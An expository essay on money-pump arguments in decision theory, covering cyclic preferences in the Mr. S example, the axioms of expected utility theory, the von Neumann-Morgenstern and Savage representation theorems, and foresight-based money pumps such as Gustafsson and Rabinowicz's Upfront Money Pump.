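# Exploitable preferences: what self-defeating choice shows about the requirements of rationality

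## Preferences, trades and sure losses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit with its desires and beliefs. Much of it concerns the structure of preferences rather than their content, such as whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. One well-known argument for such conditions starts from the fact that some combinations of preferences would lead an agent to accept a series of trades, one after another, and end up paying for something it could have kept for free. A series of offers with this effect is called a money pump, and philosophers and economists disagree about what the possibility of one shows.

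### Three contracts

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, introduced the example that began the discussion, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. Their Mr. S has a choice of three university posts. Contract A makes him a full professor at $5,000, contract B an associate professor at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is enough to outweigh the difference in rank. His preferences therefore form a cycle, although he has a respectable reason for each of them.

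Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a payment for every trade in the cycle. The candidate starts with contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the candidate slips him $20 to trade A for C. The dean then suggests that the candidate would prefer B, and the candidate pays another $20 to trade C for B. He pays a third $20 to trade B for A. He now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is already hinting at C again. In the shorter 1955 version, Mr. S pays twice, and the story ends as the department head leads up to a third bribe. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 chapter by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

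Davidson and colleagues thought the bribes only made obvious a difficulty that Mr. S would have without them. On their account, a choice is rational only if the agent prefers no other option to the one chosen. Mr. S cannot make such a choice because, whichever contract he signs, he prefers another. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, also reads them as saying that the lost money illustrates the inconsistency, and that Mr. S would be just as irrational if nobody ever exploited him. Some writers who use the example give the loss a larger role.

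### The vocabulary of preference

Theorists usually start with a single relation, X ≿ Y, which holds when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and use it to define three others.

An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. Someone who always chooses coffee over tea, and would mind getting tea, strictly prefers coffee. An agent is indifferent between X and Y, written X ∼ Y, when both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold, as most shoppers are between two cartons of the same milk. An agent has a preferential gap between X and Y, written X ∥ Y, when neither holds. A woman deciding between a job near her ageing parents and a job abroad may be unable to rank them, yet not think them equally good.

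Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent prefers neither option, but only a gap persists through small changes to the options. If one carton becomes a penny cheaper, the indifferent shopper will choose it, whereas the woman would be just as torn if the salary abroad rose by $50 a year. Gustafsson stipulates that gaps persist in this way because, without some such difference, an agent with gaps would be no easier to exploit than one who was indifferent between the same options, and the distinction would not matter in practice.

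An agent compares prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning a bicycle is a prospect. A sandwich in one's hand is, near enough, a sure prospect, meaning one with a single possible outcome. Prospects can also be the prizes of further lotteries. The notation XpY stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise.

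A souring of a prospect A, written A⁻, is the same as A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. Examples are the same flat at $20 more in rent, or the same train journey with a ten-minute delay. Souring A⁻ again gives A⁼. The respect need not be money. As Gustafsson remarks, it is not irrational to give money away if one does not prefer having more of it.

The argument relies heavily on sourings. Mr. S could keep his circular preferences and avoid losing money if he preferred never to pay for a swap. To rule this out, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y does so by some margin, perhaps a tiny one, so there is always a souring mild enough that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y. In the dean's office, this means that for each swap there is some sum, $20 or perhaps much less, that the candidate would rather pay than go without the contract he prefers.

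The last basic term is the dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect or circumstance and better in none. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives an example with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, but would still have 8 apples and 1 orange if she had refused every trade. If apples are worth anything to her, her strategy was dominated, and we can see this without knowing how she values apples against oranges. No single trade shows the problem, which is that she bought oranges for four apples each and sold them for two and three.

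### Reading a decision tree

A department head who knows more than Mr. S can take his money whatever his preferences are, so the loss doesn't show that Mr. S is irrational. Gustafsson therefore counts an argument as a money-pump argument only if the agent knows the sequence of offers in advance. Decision theorists represent such a sequence as a tree. The agent chooses at choice nodes, chance determines what happens at chance nodes, and every path ends in something the agent holds. A plan specifies what to do at each choice node that the agent can reach while following it.

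The following decision tree involves no circular preferences. Ruth owns a mug. A friend offers to swap it for a pen, and if she accepts, he will then offer to swap the pen for a teapot. Both swaps are free. Ruth likes the teapot best, then the mug, then the pen.

```
node 1 --- take the pen ---> node 2 --- take the teapot ---> teapot
   |                            |
   |                            +------ keep the pen ------> pen
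   |
   +------ keep the mug -----------------------------------> mug
```

If Ruth treated the first offer as the only choice she would ever make, she would refuse it, since she prefers the mug to the pen. Decision theorists call this myopic choice. Backward induction starts with the last choice, at node 2, where Ruth would choose the teapot over the pen. She can predict this at node 1, so her first choice is in effect between the teapot and the mug. She prefers the teapot, so she accepts the pen and then trades it for the teapot.

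Besides her ranking of the three objects, the reasoning depends on Ruth expecting that her tastes will stay the same and that she will act on them at node 2. It also assumes that only the pen and the teapot matter at node 2, because the mug is out of reach and whether it was wise to give it up is irrelevant. The general principle, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from the point of choice. Resolute choice is the policy of adopting a plan at the start and keeping to it even when one's preferences among the remaining options favour leaving it. Some of its defenders reject Decision-Tree Separability.

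A candidate who used backward induction would also avoid the loss in the simplest version of the dean's sequence of offers, but the dean could still exploit him by rearranging them. The money pumps that matter most for the argument are those Gustafsson calls forcing, in which the agent's preferences require each step towards the loss. In a non-forcing pump, the agent can rationally take every step but could just as rationally refuse at some point.

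### Expected utility theory and its axioms

The standard theory of rational preference, and the one that money-pump arguments usually serve to defend, is expected utility theory. It holds that there is a function u, which assigns a number to every final outcome, such that the agent ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average of u. Write X(o) for the probability that prospect X gives to outcome o. Then for all prospects X and Y:

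X ≿ Y if and only if Σ X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ Y(o)·u(o),

where each sum runs over all possible outcomes. Suppose that u is 10 for Ruth's teapot, 6 for her mug and 0 for the pen. A coin toss between the teapot and the pen then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and she would rather keep the mug. At a 70 per cent chance of the teapot the figure is 7 and she would gamble. The numbers only describe how she ranks prospects. Doubling all of them would describe the same preferences, and nothing in the theory says that Ruth has such numbers in her head.

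At least for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, that claim follows from four conditions that involve no numbers except probabilities.

The first is completeness: for any two prospects, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.

X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.

The woman with the two job offers violates the axiom, as does anyone with a preferential gap. Davidson and colleagues already questioned whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They answered that their version of the axiom covers only a given set of alternatives, which can be read as limited to things the agent can compare.

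Transitivity requires preferences to carry over along a chain.

If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.

Mr. S violates transitivity, since he likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, but does not like A at least as much as C. A violation does not require a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent within each pair. But he can tell one lump from three, and prefers three.

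Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, mixing each with the same chance of a third prospect Z does not change that preference.

If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

Violations of independence look much more reasonable. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both carry a risk of nothing and the first has the bigger prize. The second pair of prospects is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. The mixing turns the certain $1 million into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the even chance of $3 million into a one-in-three chance. Independence requires her preference to stay the same after this mixing, but it has reversed.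 The axiom has several versions, some logically stronger than others; this is the one Gustafsson uses in his list of four.

Continuity, finally, says that no outcome is so good or so bad that its mere possibility swamps everything else.

If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

Ruth's preferences satisfy continuity because she prefers a 70 per cent chance of the teapot, with the pen otherwise, to the mug, but prefers the mug if the chance is only 50 per cent. The standard example of a violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for the second bar. Most people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to get to a sweet shop, though refusing the risk seems prudent when the case is described in terms of candy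 bars and sudden death.

### Tastes and their structure

The four axioms don't determine what anyone should want. Davidson and colleagues compared them to logic, which sets conditions on rational belief without settling what is true. They agreed with Kant that necessary conditions of rational evaluation can be stated in purely formal terms but, unlike him, denied that any particular values follow from them. Yudkowsky makes the same point with pizza. Someone who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion can end up paying a penny to get back the slice he began with. Any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would spare him the penny, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. The axioms likewise allow Mr. S to care more about rank than salary, or the reverse.

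The objection to Mr. S must therefore concern how his preferences fit together, not his taste in jobs, and the $60 makes that objection easy to believe. The other violations are harder to judge. The woman with two job offers has not paid anyone anything, the person who takes the certain million has an understandable reason for each choice, and the cautious lover of candy bars seems unusually safe. Gustafsson argues that agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence are open to money pumps, and that those who violate continuity are open to something close to one. Even if he is right, we still need to know why a loss in a situation that may never arise should count against preferences that each seem reasonable on their own. If tastes themselves are beyond criticism, what, if anything, is wrong with preferences that break these conditions?

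## Deriving a utility function from axioms

One way to answer is to set losses aside and ask what the four conditions together imply. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four ranks prospects as if she gave each outcome a number and always preferred the prospect with the higher average. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

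People facing a risk have no obvious reason to care about averages. A nervous person might rank prospects by their worst possible outcome, and a hopeful person by their best. Either ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, even though none of them involves averaging. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* treats representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximizing expected utility because they derive a strong conclusion from premises that look weak.

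### The theorem in both directions

The version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* assumes finitely many outcomes and an agent with preferences over every probabilistic mixture of them. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, whose expected value ranks the mixtures in the same order she does.

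The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u represents her preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

The axioms follow easily from the utility function. Completeness holds because, of any two average utilities, one is at least as great as the other, and transitivity holds because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers. Independence holds because mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third shrinks the difference between their averages but cannot reverse it. Continuity holds because a small enough change in a probability makes only a small change in the average.

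Mr. S therefore has no utility function, because no three numbers can each be greater than the next with the last greater than the first. The woman with two job offers has none either. If both jobs had the same utility for her, an extra $50 a year would make her prefer the one that offered it, and it does not. For the person who takes the certain million, let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $1 million be m and that of $3 million be n. Her first choice requires m > ½n. Her second requires ⅓n > ⅔m, which means ½n > m, so no values of m and n satisfy both.

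### From indifference to numbers

The harder direction is to construct the utility function from the preferences. Ruth's teapot, mug and pen are enough to show how to do this and where utilities such as 10, 6 and 0 could come from.

Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, with the teapot best and the pen worst. We can give the teapot a utility of 1 and the pen 0. (If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, any constant function will do.) The order does not determine where the mug belongs between them, and numbers that record only an order cannot be usefully averaged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the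 first.

The missing information comes from gambles between the teapot and the pen. Ruth prefers a higher chance of the teapot to a lower one, and even this obvious-seeming preference depends on independence. For example, a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the teapot and one with a 60 per cent chance both include a 60 per cent chance of the teapot and a 20 per cent chance of the pen. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the first gives the teapot and the second gives the pen. Ruth prefers the teapot to the pen, so by independence she prefers the first gamble.

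As the chance of the teapot falls gradually from 100 per cent to zero, Ruth goes from preferring the gamble to preferring the mug. Because she likes each gamble less than the one before, transitivity ensures that she does not switch back. Suppose that the threshold is 60 per cent. If she strictly preferred the gamble at exactly 60 per cent, then by continuity she would also prefer some gamble with a lower chance of the teapot, so the threshold would be lower. By the same reasoning, if she strictly preferred the mug at that point, the threshold would be higher. By completeness, she must therefore be indifferent at 60 per cent, so the mug's utility is 0.6.

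The last step extends the scale to all other prospects. Let X be a 20 per cent chance of the teapot, a 50 per cent chance of the mug and a 30 per cent chance of the pen. Ruth is indifferent between the mug and the 60 per cent gamble, so by independence, replacing the mug with the gamble gives a prospect she likes exactly as much as X. This new prospect contains only the teapot and the pen, with a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 chance of the teapot. Let Y be a 90 per cent chance of the mug and a 10 per cent chance of the pen. The same replacement gives a 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 chance of the teapot. Ruth prefers the higher chance of the teapot, so by transitivity she prefers Y to X.

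The figures 0.5 and 0.54 are the expected utilities of X and Y. Expected utility is an average because an outcome's utility is itself a probability, and the probabilities in a two-stage gamble are combined by multiplying and adding.

The replacement step needs independence to hold for indifference as well as for strict preference. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalizes the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each inference, and states the requirement for indifference as a separate clause of the axiom. That clause already follows from independence for strict preference together with the other three axioms. The replacement step also treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall chances. Someone might prefer the two-stage gamble because she enjoys the suspense of a second draw, but a full description of her outcomes would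 include that suspense.

### What the numbers measure

The choice of 1 for the teapot and 0 for the pen was arbitrary. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains that the freedom in the utility function comes from this choice. Any two numbers will do as long as the better outcome gets the higher one, and the indifference points then determine the rest. The mug gets 6 if the two numbers are 10 and 0, and 3.4 if they are 5 and 1. In both cases, its value is six-tenths of the way from the lower number to the higher.

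It therefore makes no sense to say that the mug is worth six-tenths as much to Ruth as the teapot, since on the second scale the ratio is 0.68. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out that ratios of differences are the same on every scale. The difference in utility between the pen and the mug is always one and a half times the difference between the mug and the teapot. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. They have the same utility function, though one may love Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the other two cities.

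Ruth's preferences can also be described without averaging. We could replace each utility u with 2 to the power of u and get the same ranking of prospects from a weighted geometric mean, which raises each new number to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Thoma cites several philosophers who make the general point that an agent who satisfies the axioms may also fit other descriptions. We need something besides the theorem to show that the numbers in one of these descriptions correspond to Ruth's desires.

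### Savage's derivation of probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, which is reasonable for a raffle but less so for most decisions. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather statistics, but she has to judge how well they apply to today. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Frank Ramsey had outlined a similar result in 1926.

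Savage's agent chooses between acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, where the states are the possibilities she is uncertain about and cannot control. For instance, walking without an umbrella leaves her wet if it rains and comfortable if it does not.

The mountaineer's choices between bets reveal what she thinks likely. Suppose she can choose between winning a prize if the weather is fine and winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the first bet, Savage takes her to think fine weather more likely than heads. One of his axioms requires her preference to be the same for every prize, since otherwise she might bet on the weather for a tent and on the coin for a bottle of whisky.

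To turn "more likely" into a number, we need other events for comparison. Suppose she would rather bet on fine weather than on heads in one coin toss, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on fine weather. If she regards the coin as fair, her probability for fine weather is between ½ and ¾, and we can narrow the range as much as we like by considering more tosses. Another axiom ensures that there are enough small events to do this.

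Savage has four more axioms. Preferences over acts must be complete and transitive, the agent must not be indifferent between all acts, and her ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state in which they occur. The fourth is the sure-thing principle, which does the work of independence: in comparing two acts, she should ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. An agent who satisfies all six axioms ranks acts by

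U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. Her probability function P is unique, and u is unique up to scale and zero point.

To get this result, Savage had to assume that the agent has a great many preferences. She must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that leads to a wet walk even if it does not rain or, in Thoma's example, one that would make her very happy even if the apocalypse happened tomorrow. Some of the axioms also seem to be included because the proof needs them. Someone who distinguishes only finitely many states violates the axiom about small events, but she could still maximize expected utility and need not be irrational.

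### Defending the axioms without exploitation

Both theorems show that if rationality requires the axioms, it also requires preferences that fit expected utility theory. Anyone who argues for the theory this way must therefore justify the axioms. Defenders have given several reasons for accepting them that have nothing to do with losing money.

Savage relied on reflection. When he first considered the economist Maurice Allais's gambles, which resemble the choices between $1 million and $3 million, his preferences violated his own theory. He then redescribed the gambles as a draw of numbered tickets, changed one of his preferences and said that he had corrected an error.

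We can do the same for the million-dollar choices with three tickets. In the second pair of prospects, ticket 1 pays nothing under either prospect, and tickets 2 and 3 offer the same choice as the first pair. Someone who sees the problem this way may well decide that she should choose the same way in both cases.

This explains the appeal of independence well, but it persuades only those who change their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think both that rationality requires independence and that Allais's pattern of choice is not irrational. On reflection, they can see that they must give up one of these beliefs, but not which one.

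Sometimes theorists justify an axiom by the theorem it helps prove. Richard Jeffrey, who developed an alternative to Savage's theory in the 1960s, said of one of his assumptions, "The axiom is there because we need it." He justified it by the plausibility of the result he wanted to deduce. That may be reasonable for someone who already accepts expected utility theory, but it cannot help persuade anyone else.

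Other defenders argue that some of the axioms are part of what preference means. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If preferring something means judging it better, then someone with circular preferences is like someone who says that the first of three people is taller than the second, the second taller than the third, and the third taller than the first. Larry Temkin and others reply that different features may matter in different comparisons. Speed might matter most between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. Broome answers that if the comparison changes something about a car that the agent cares about, the description of the option should include that change, and that otherwise the car should be just as desirable as before.

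Many economists treat preferences as dispositions to choose, which may seem to make completeness true by definition as well, since an agent who faces two options has to choose somehow. Thoma observes that this reading removes the distinction between indifference and a preferential gap, so it leaves out the difficulty facing the woman with two job offers. Neither this reading nor the one that treats preferences as judgements about what is better secures both completeness and transitivity. Completeness is in doubt on the judgement reading, because the agent may have made no judgement about some pairs. Transitivity doesn't follow if preferences are dispositions to choose, because nothing in that definition prevents someone's choices between pairs from going round in a circle.

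Donald Davidson, who helped introduce Mr. S, later argued that we can infer people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour only if we assume that these attitudes mostly fit together. David Lewis argued that expected utility theory captures the constraints Davidson had in mind. On this view, someone who violated the axioms everywhere would be impossible to interpret. David Velleman adds that conforming to the theory makes people more intelligible to themselves and others, which gives them a reason to conform. The argument is strongest against wholesale violations and has less force against Mr. S, whose reasons for each preference are easy to understand.

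Finally, a theorist may defend an axiom as an idealization. Li accepts that people sometimes find options hard to compare, but assumes completeness because it simplifies the model. That is a good reason to use the axiom in economics, but not to criticize the woman with two job offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other requirements. She can usually fill them in several ways, each with its own utility function, so this weaker condition does not give her a single scale.

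### The two routes compared

The table compares a representation theorem with an argument from money pumps.

| | Representation theorem | Money-pump argument |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | All the axioms together, and preferences over a very large set of prospects | Preferences over the prospects in a decision tree, willingness to pay for what one prefers, and principles for choosing over time |
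| Conclusion | A utility function, and in Savage's theorem also probabilities | One condition on preferences |
| Consequence of violating a condition | No utility function of the required kind exists | In some possible situation, the agent pays for what she could have kept for free |
| Sequences of choices | Not needed | Needed |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction and notes that writers on AI alignment often call representation theorems "coherence theorems", whether they argue for the axioms or assume them.

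The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one time, so it does not depend on foresight or Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who rejects every money-pump argument because they doubt either of these can still accept the axioms on reflection. A money pump for Mr. S needs only three contracts and some small payments, but to construct a utility function for him, we would also need to know his preferences over gambles, such as a 37 per cent chance of becoming a full professor.

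Suppose Mr. S learns from the theorem that he has no utility function. He may reply that he never wanted one. The theorem's premises do not help him decide whether to give up his preferences or the axioms. If he is sure of the axioms, he should change his preferences, but if he is sure that his preferences are reasonable, he should reject transitivity, and expected utility theory with it.

Thoma explains that whether Mr. S fails to maximize expected utility depends on what utility is. Constructivists think a utility function is only a convenient summary of someone's preferences. Mr. S's preferences have no such summary, so there is nothing he fails to maximize. Constructivists can tell him to adopt preferences that satisfy the axioms, but he has just questioned that advice.

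Realists think that utility measures something psychological, such as the strength of a desire, which an agent has whether or not she satisfies the axioms. They can say that she fails to maximize utility, but they need a separate argument that she ought to maximize it. Richard Pettigrew offers one that doesn't use the representation theorem. If utility captures everything an agent cares about, it seems plausible that she should be guided by her best estimate of how much utility an act will produce. Pettigrew appeals to Bruno de Finetti's result that any weighted sum other than the expectation is a worse estimate, because the expectation is closer to the truth whatever happens.

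The dean's bribes, by contrast, cost Mr. S something he already cares about. Suppose he reverses his third preference to avoid paying them, so that he now prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. This removes the cycle, but the argument against cycles does not settle how he should compare B with a coin toss between A and C, or whether he must be able to compare them at all. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives him a utility function only if his preferences also satisfy completeness, independence and continuity.

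Gustafsson uses both routes in this way, supporting the axioms with money pumps and then deriving expected utility from them with a representation result. This requires an argument for every axiom. Without continuity, for instance, the cautious lover of candy bars could satisfy the other three axioms and still have no utility function.

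## The case that exploitable preferences defeat themselves

If the dean's bribes count against anything, they count against cycles of strict preference, the clearest violations of transitivity. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), divides the traditional case against cycles into two claims. The first is that a trader can lead an agent with cyclic preferences through a series of exchanges that leaves him with what he started with, but poorer. The second is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. Rabinowicz attributes both claims to Davidson and colleagues and to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa (1968). The attribution fits Davidson and colleagues only loosely, because they thought Mr. S had a problem before anyone asked him for a bribe, whereas other writers put more weight on the loss.

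### Losing by one's own standards

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on how advanced AI systems would behave, Omohundro (2009) counts a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". His simplest example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, using time and energy to end up where he started. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, retells the story with taxi rides between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. He calls it self-defeating to pay a penny and end up with the same slice of pizza you started with.

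He uses "self-defeating" to mean that the agent loses by a standard the agent already accepts. Mr. S would rather have contract A than contract A with $20 less, but his trades leave him with contract A and $20 less. If he enjoyed bribing deans, or if Omohundro's traveller loved long drives, each would have gained something from the round trip and might not have lost overall.

The loss does not require anyone to be trying to exploit the person either, and nobody sets out to profit from the traveller. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty imagines an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, who could be a kindly old man trying to get people the flavours they want. He lets his customers decide how small a fee to pay, as long as they pay something. A customer with cyclic preferences still goes home with her original pint and less money.

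Rabinowicz explains why defenders of the argument fault the preferences and not just the swaps. Preferences are supposed to determine how an agent acts, so if acting on them can be plainly self-defeating, something seems to be wrong with them. We can't tell from the loss which preference to change, since Mr. S could break the cycle at any of its three points.

### The argument step by step

Gustafsson builds the argument from premises that one can accept or reject separately. Here is the argument applied to Mr. S, where A⁻ is the full professorship less a small payment.

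1. Mr. S prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. Anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so if the payment is small enough, Mr. S also prefers A⁻ to B.
3. There is a possible sequence of offers, all known to Mr. S in advance, in which choosing rationally on these preferences leads him to A⁻, although he would have kept A by refusing every offer.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
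5. If certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have them in any situation.
6. Mr. S's preferences are therefore irrational.

Premise 4 is what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability. If an agent knows what offers are coming and could keep X by refusing them all, he must not follow a plan that leaves him with a souring of X that he likes less than X.

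This is narrower than a ban on dominated strategies. John Cantwell devised a tree in which an agent with cyclic preferences always pays for something he could have had for free, though not necessarily for the thing he started with. Mr. S might start with A and end with C minus $20, which he prefers to A. The dean, who has given up C, may not have gained anything. Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation. He adds that a wider principle would also classify people with perfectly rational preferences as irrational in some cases with infinitely many trades.

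The conduct that is rational according to premise 3 is irrational according to premise 4. If both premises are true, Mr. S's preferences can put him in a position where he has to violate some requirement of rationality, and by premise 5 the preferences are at fault. Gustafsson defends premise 5 by arguing that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether Mr. S is rational should not depend on whether he happens to meet a dean like this one. Rabinowicz doubts that this kind of vulnerability proves irrationality by itself, and a merely possible loss is easier to dismiss than an actual one.

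Philosophers have argued most about premise 3. To support it, they need to produce a suitable sequence of offers, and the obvious one fails.

### Seeing the trades coming

In the standard sequence, the dean offers Mr. S contract C for A, then B for C, then A for B. Only the last trade has to cost him anything.

```
node 1 --- take C ---> node 2 --- take B ---> node 3 --- pay for A ---> A⁻
   |                      |                      |
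   |                      |                      +------ keep B ------> B
   |                      |
   |                      +------ keep C -----------------------------> C
   |
   +------ keep A ----------------------------------------------------> A
```

If Mr. S treats each offer as the only one, he accepts all three and ends up with A⁻. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees where the trades lead can refuse to go on.

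Backward induction makes the objection precise. At node 3, Mr. S would choose A⁻ over B, so taking B at node 2 would lead him to A⁻. He prefers C to A⁻, so he would keep C at node 2. His choice at node 1 is therefore in effect between C and A. He prefers C, so he exchanges his full professorship for the assistant professorship, turns down the next offer and pays nothing.

Many philosophers thought this refuted the claim that a trader could exploit cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz recalls that he argued along the same lines in 1995, and that Edward McClennen, a leading critic of backward induction, agreed that such reasoning would stop the money pump.

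Mr. S escapes because he predicts his own choices. Choosing an outcome he likes and aiming for it would not be enough. Gustafsson considers a rule for choosing among options in a cycle that would let Mr. S aim for A, B or C, but not A⁻. Suppose he aims for B. He accepts two trades and reaches node 3 holding B, but there he prefers paying for A to keeping B.

### A dean who asks again

The foresight objection works because Mr. S can end the trading by refusing an offer. In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a more persistent trader could exploit an agent who uses backward induction. Suppose there are exactly three rounds. In each round the dean offers to swap whichever contract Mr. S holds for the next one in the cycle, and if Mr. S refuses, the dean repeats the offer in the next round. Mr. S can still keep A for free by refusing three times.

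The table works backwards from the last round. The middle columns show the contract Mr. S would end up with, assuming he follows his preferences in later rounds.

| Round | Mr. S holds | If he accepts | If he refuses | He prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | A | accept |
| 3 | C | B | C | accept |
| 3 | B | A⁻ | B | accept |
| 2 | A | B | C | accept |
| 2 | C | A⁻ | B | accept |
| 1 | A | A⁻ | B | accept |

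In the first round, Mr. S foresees that accepting will lead to A⁻, and that if he refuses, he will trade A for C in the second round and C for B in the third. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he accepts and knowingly makes all three trades.

The weak point is the prediction about what happens after a refusal. If the table is right, refusing in the first round is irrational. So when Mr. S predicts what he would do next, he assumes that, having just chosen irrationally, he would be rational from then on and would expect to be. He needs a reason to assume this, because one mistake is some evidence that he will make another.

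Rabinowicz answered that in such a short sequence the agent could dismiss a single slip as an isolated error. Dougherty points out that this does not help with an agent who already had little confidence in his own rationality. Someone who had refused twice might well conclude that he was prone to this kind of mistake.

Gustafsson describes a set of expectations that would let Mr. S avoid being exploited. Suppose Mr. S thinks that if he accepted the first trade, he would irrationally refuse the next two and end up with C. He also thinks that if he refused the first trade, he would choose rationally afterwards and get B. He prefers B to C, so he should refuse. Accepting is then irrational, and the mistakes he predicts would come only after an irrational choice. These expectations are consistent. To rule them out, we would have to insist that a rational person would still expect to choose rationally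 even after making an irrational choice.

### Paying at the start

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the dean first offers to let Mr. S keep contract A for $20, with no more trades. If Mr. S refuses, the dean offers him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

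```
node 1 --- refuse ---> node 2 --- refuse ---> node 3 --- refuse ---> A
   |                      |                      |
   |                      |                      +------ take C ---> C
   |                      |
   |                      +------ take B --------------------------> B
   |
   +------ pay $20 to keep A --------------------------------------> A⁻
```

At node 3, Mr. S would take C because he prefers it to A. Refusing at node 2 would therefore get him C, and he prefers B, so he would take B. Refusing at node 1 would therefore get him B, and he prefers A⁻, so he pays the dean $20 for the contract he already has. He could keep it for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he would accept the second.

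Backward induction now recommends accepting at every node, and accepting ends the sequence, so no recommended choice leads to another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a tree BI-terminating. This lets them assume much less about Mr. S. They assume only that, as long as he has made no irrational choice, he remains rational and expects to remain so as long as he makes none.

The proof is by contradiction, and it does not depend on what Mr. S would do after a mistake. Suppose it is rational to refuse at node 1. Then Mr. S reaches node 2 still rational and still trusting his own rationality. Now suppose it is also rational to refuse at node 2. He would then still be rational at node 3 and would take C, and at node 2 he would foresee this. But he prefers B to C, so refusing at node 2 would not be rational. A rational Mr. S would therefore take B at node 2. He foresees this at node 1, where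 he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing at node 1 is not rational, which contradicts the first supposition.

The same reasoning fails with repeated offers, where the recommended first move is to accept a trade that leads to two more choices. To show that refusing is irrational, we would need to know that accepting leads to A⁻. We cannot know this until we have shown that accepting is rational, because after an irrational acceptance Mr. S might make further mistakes and end up with C.

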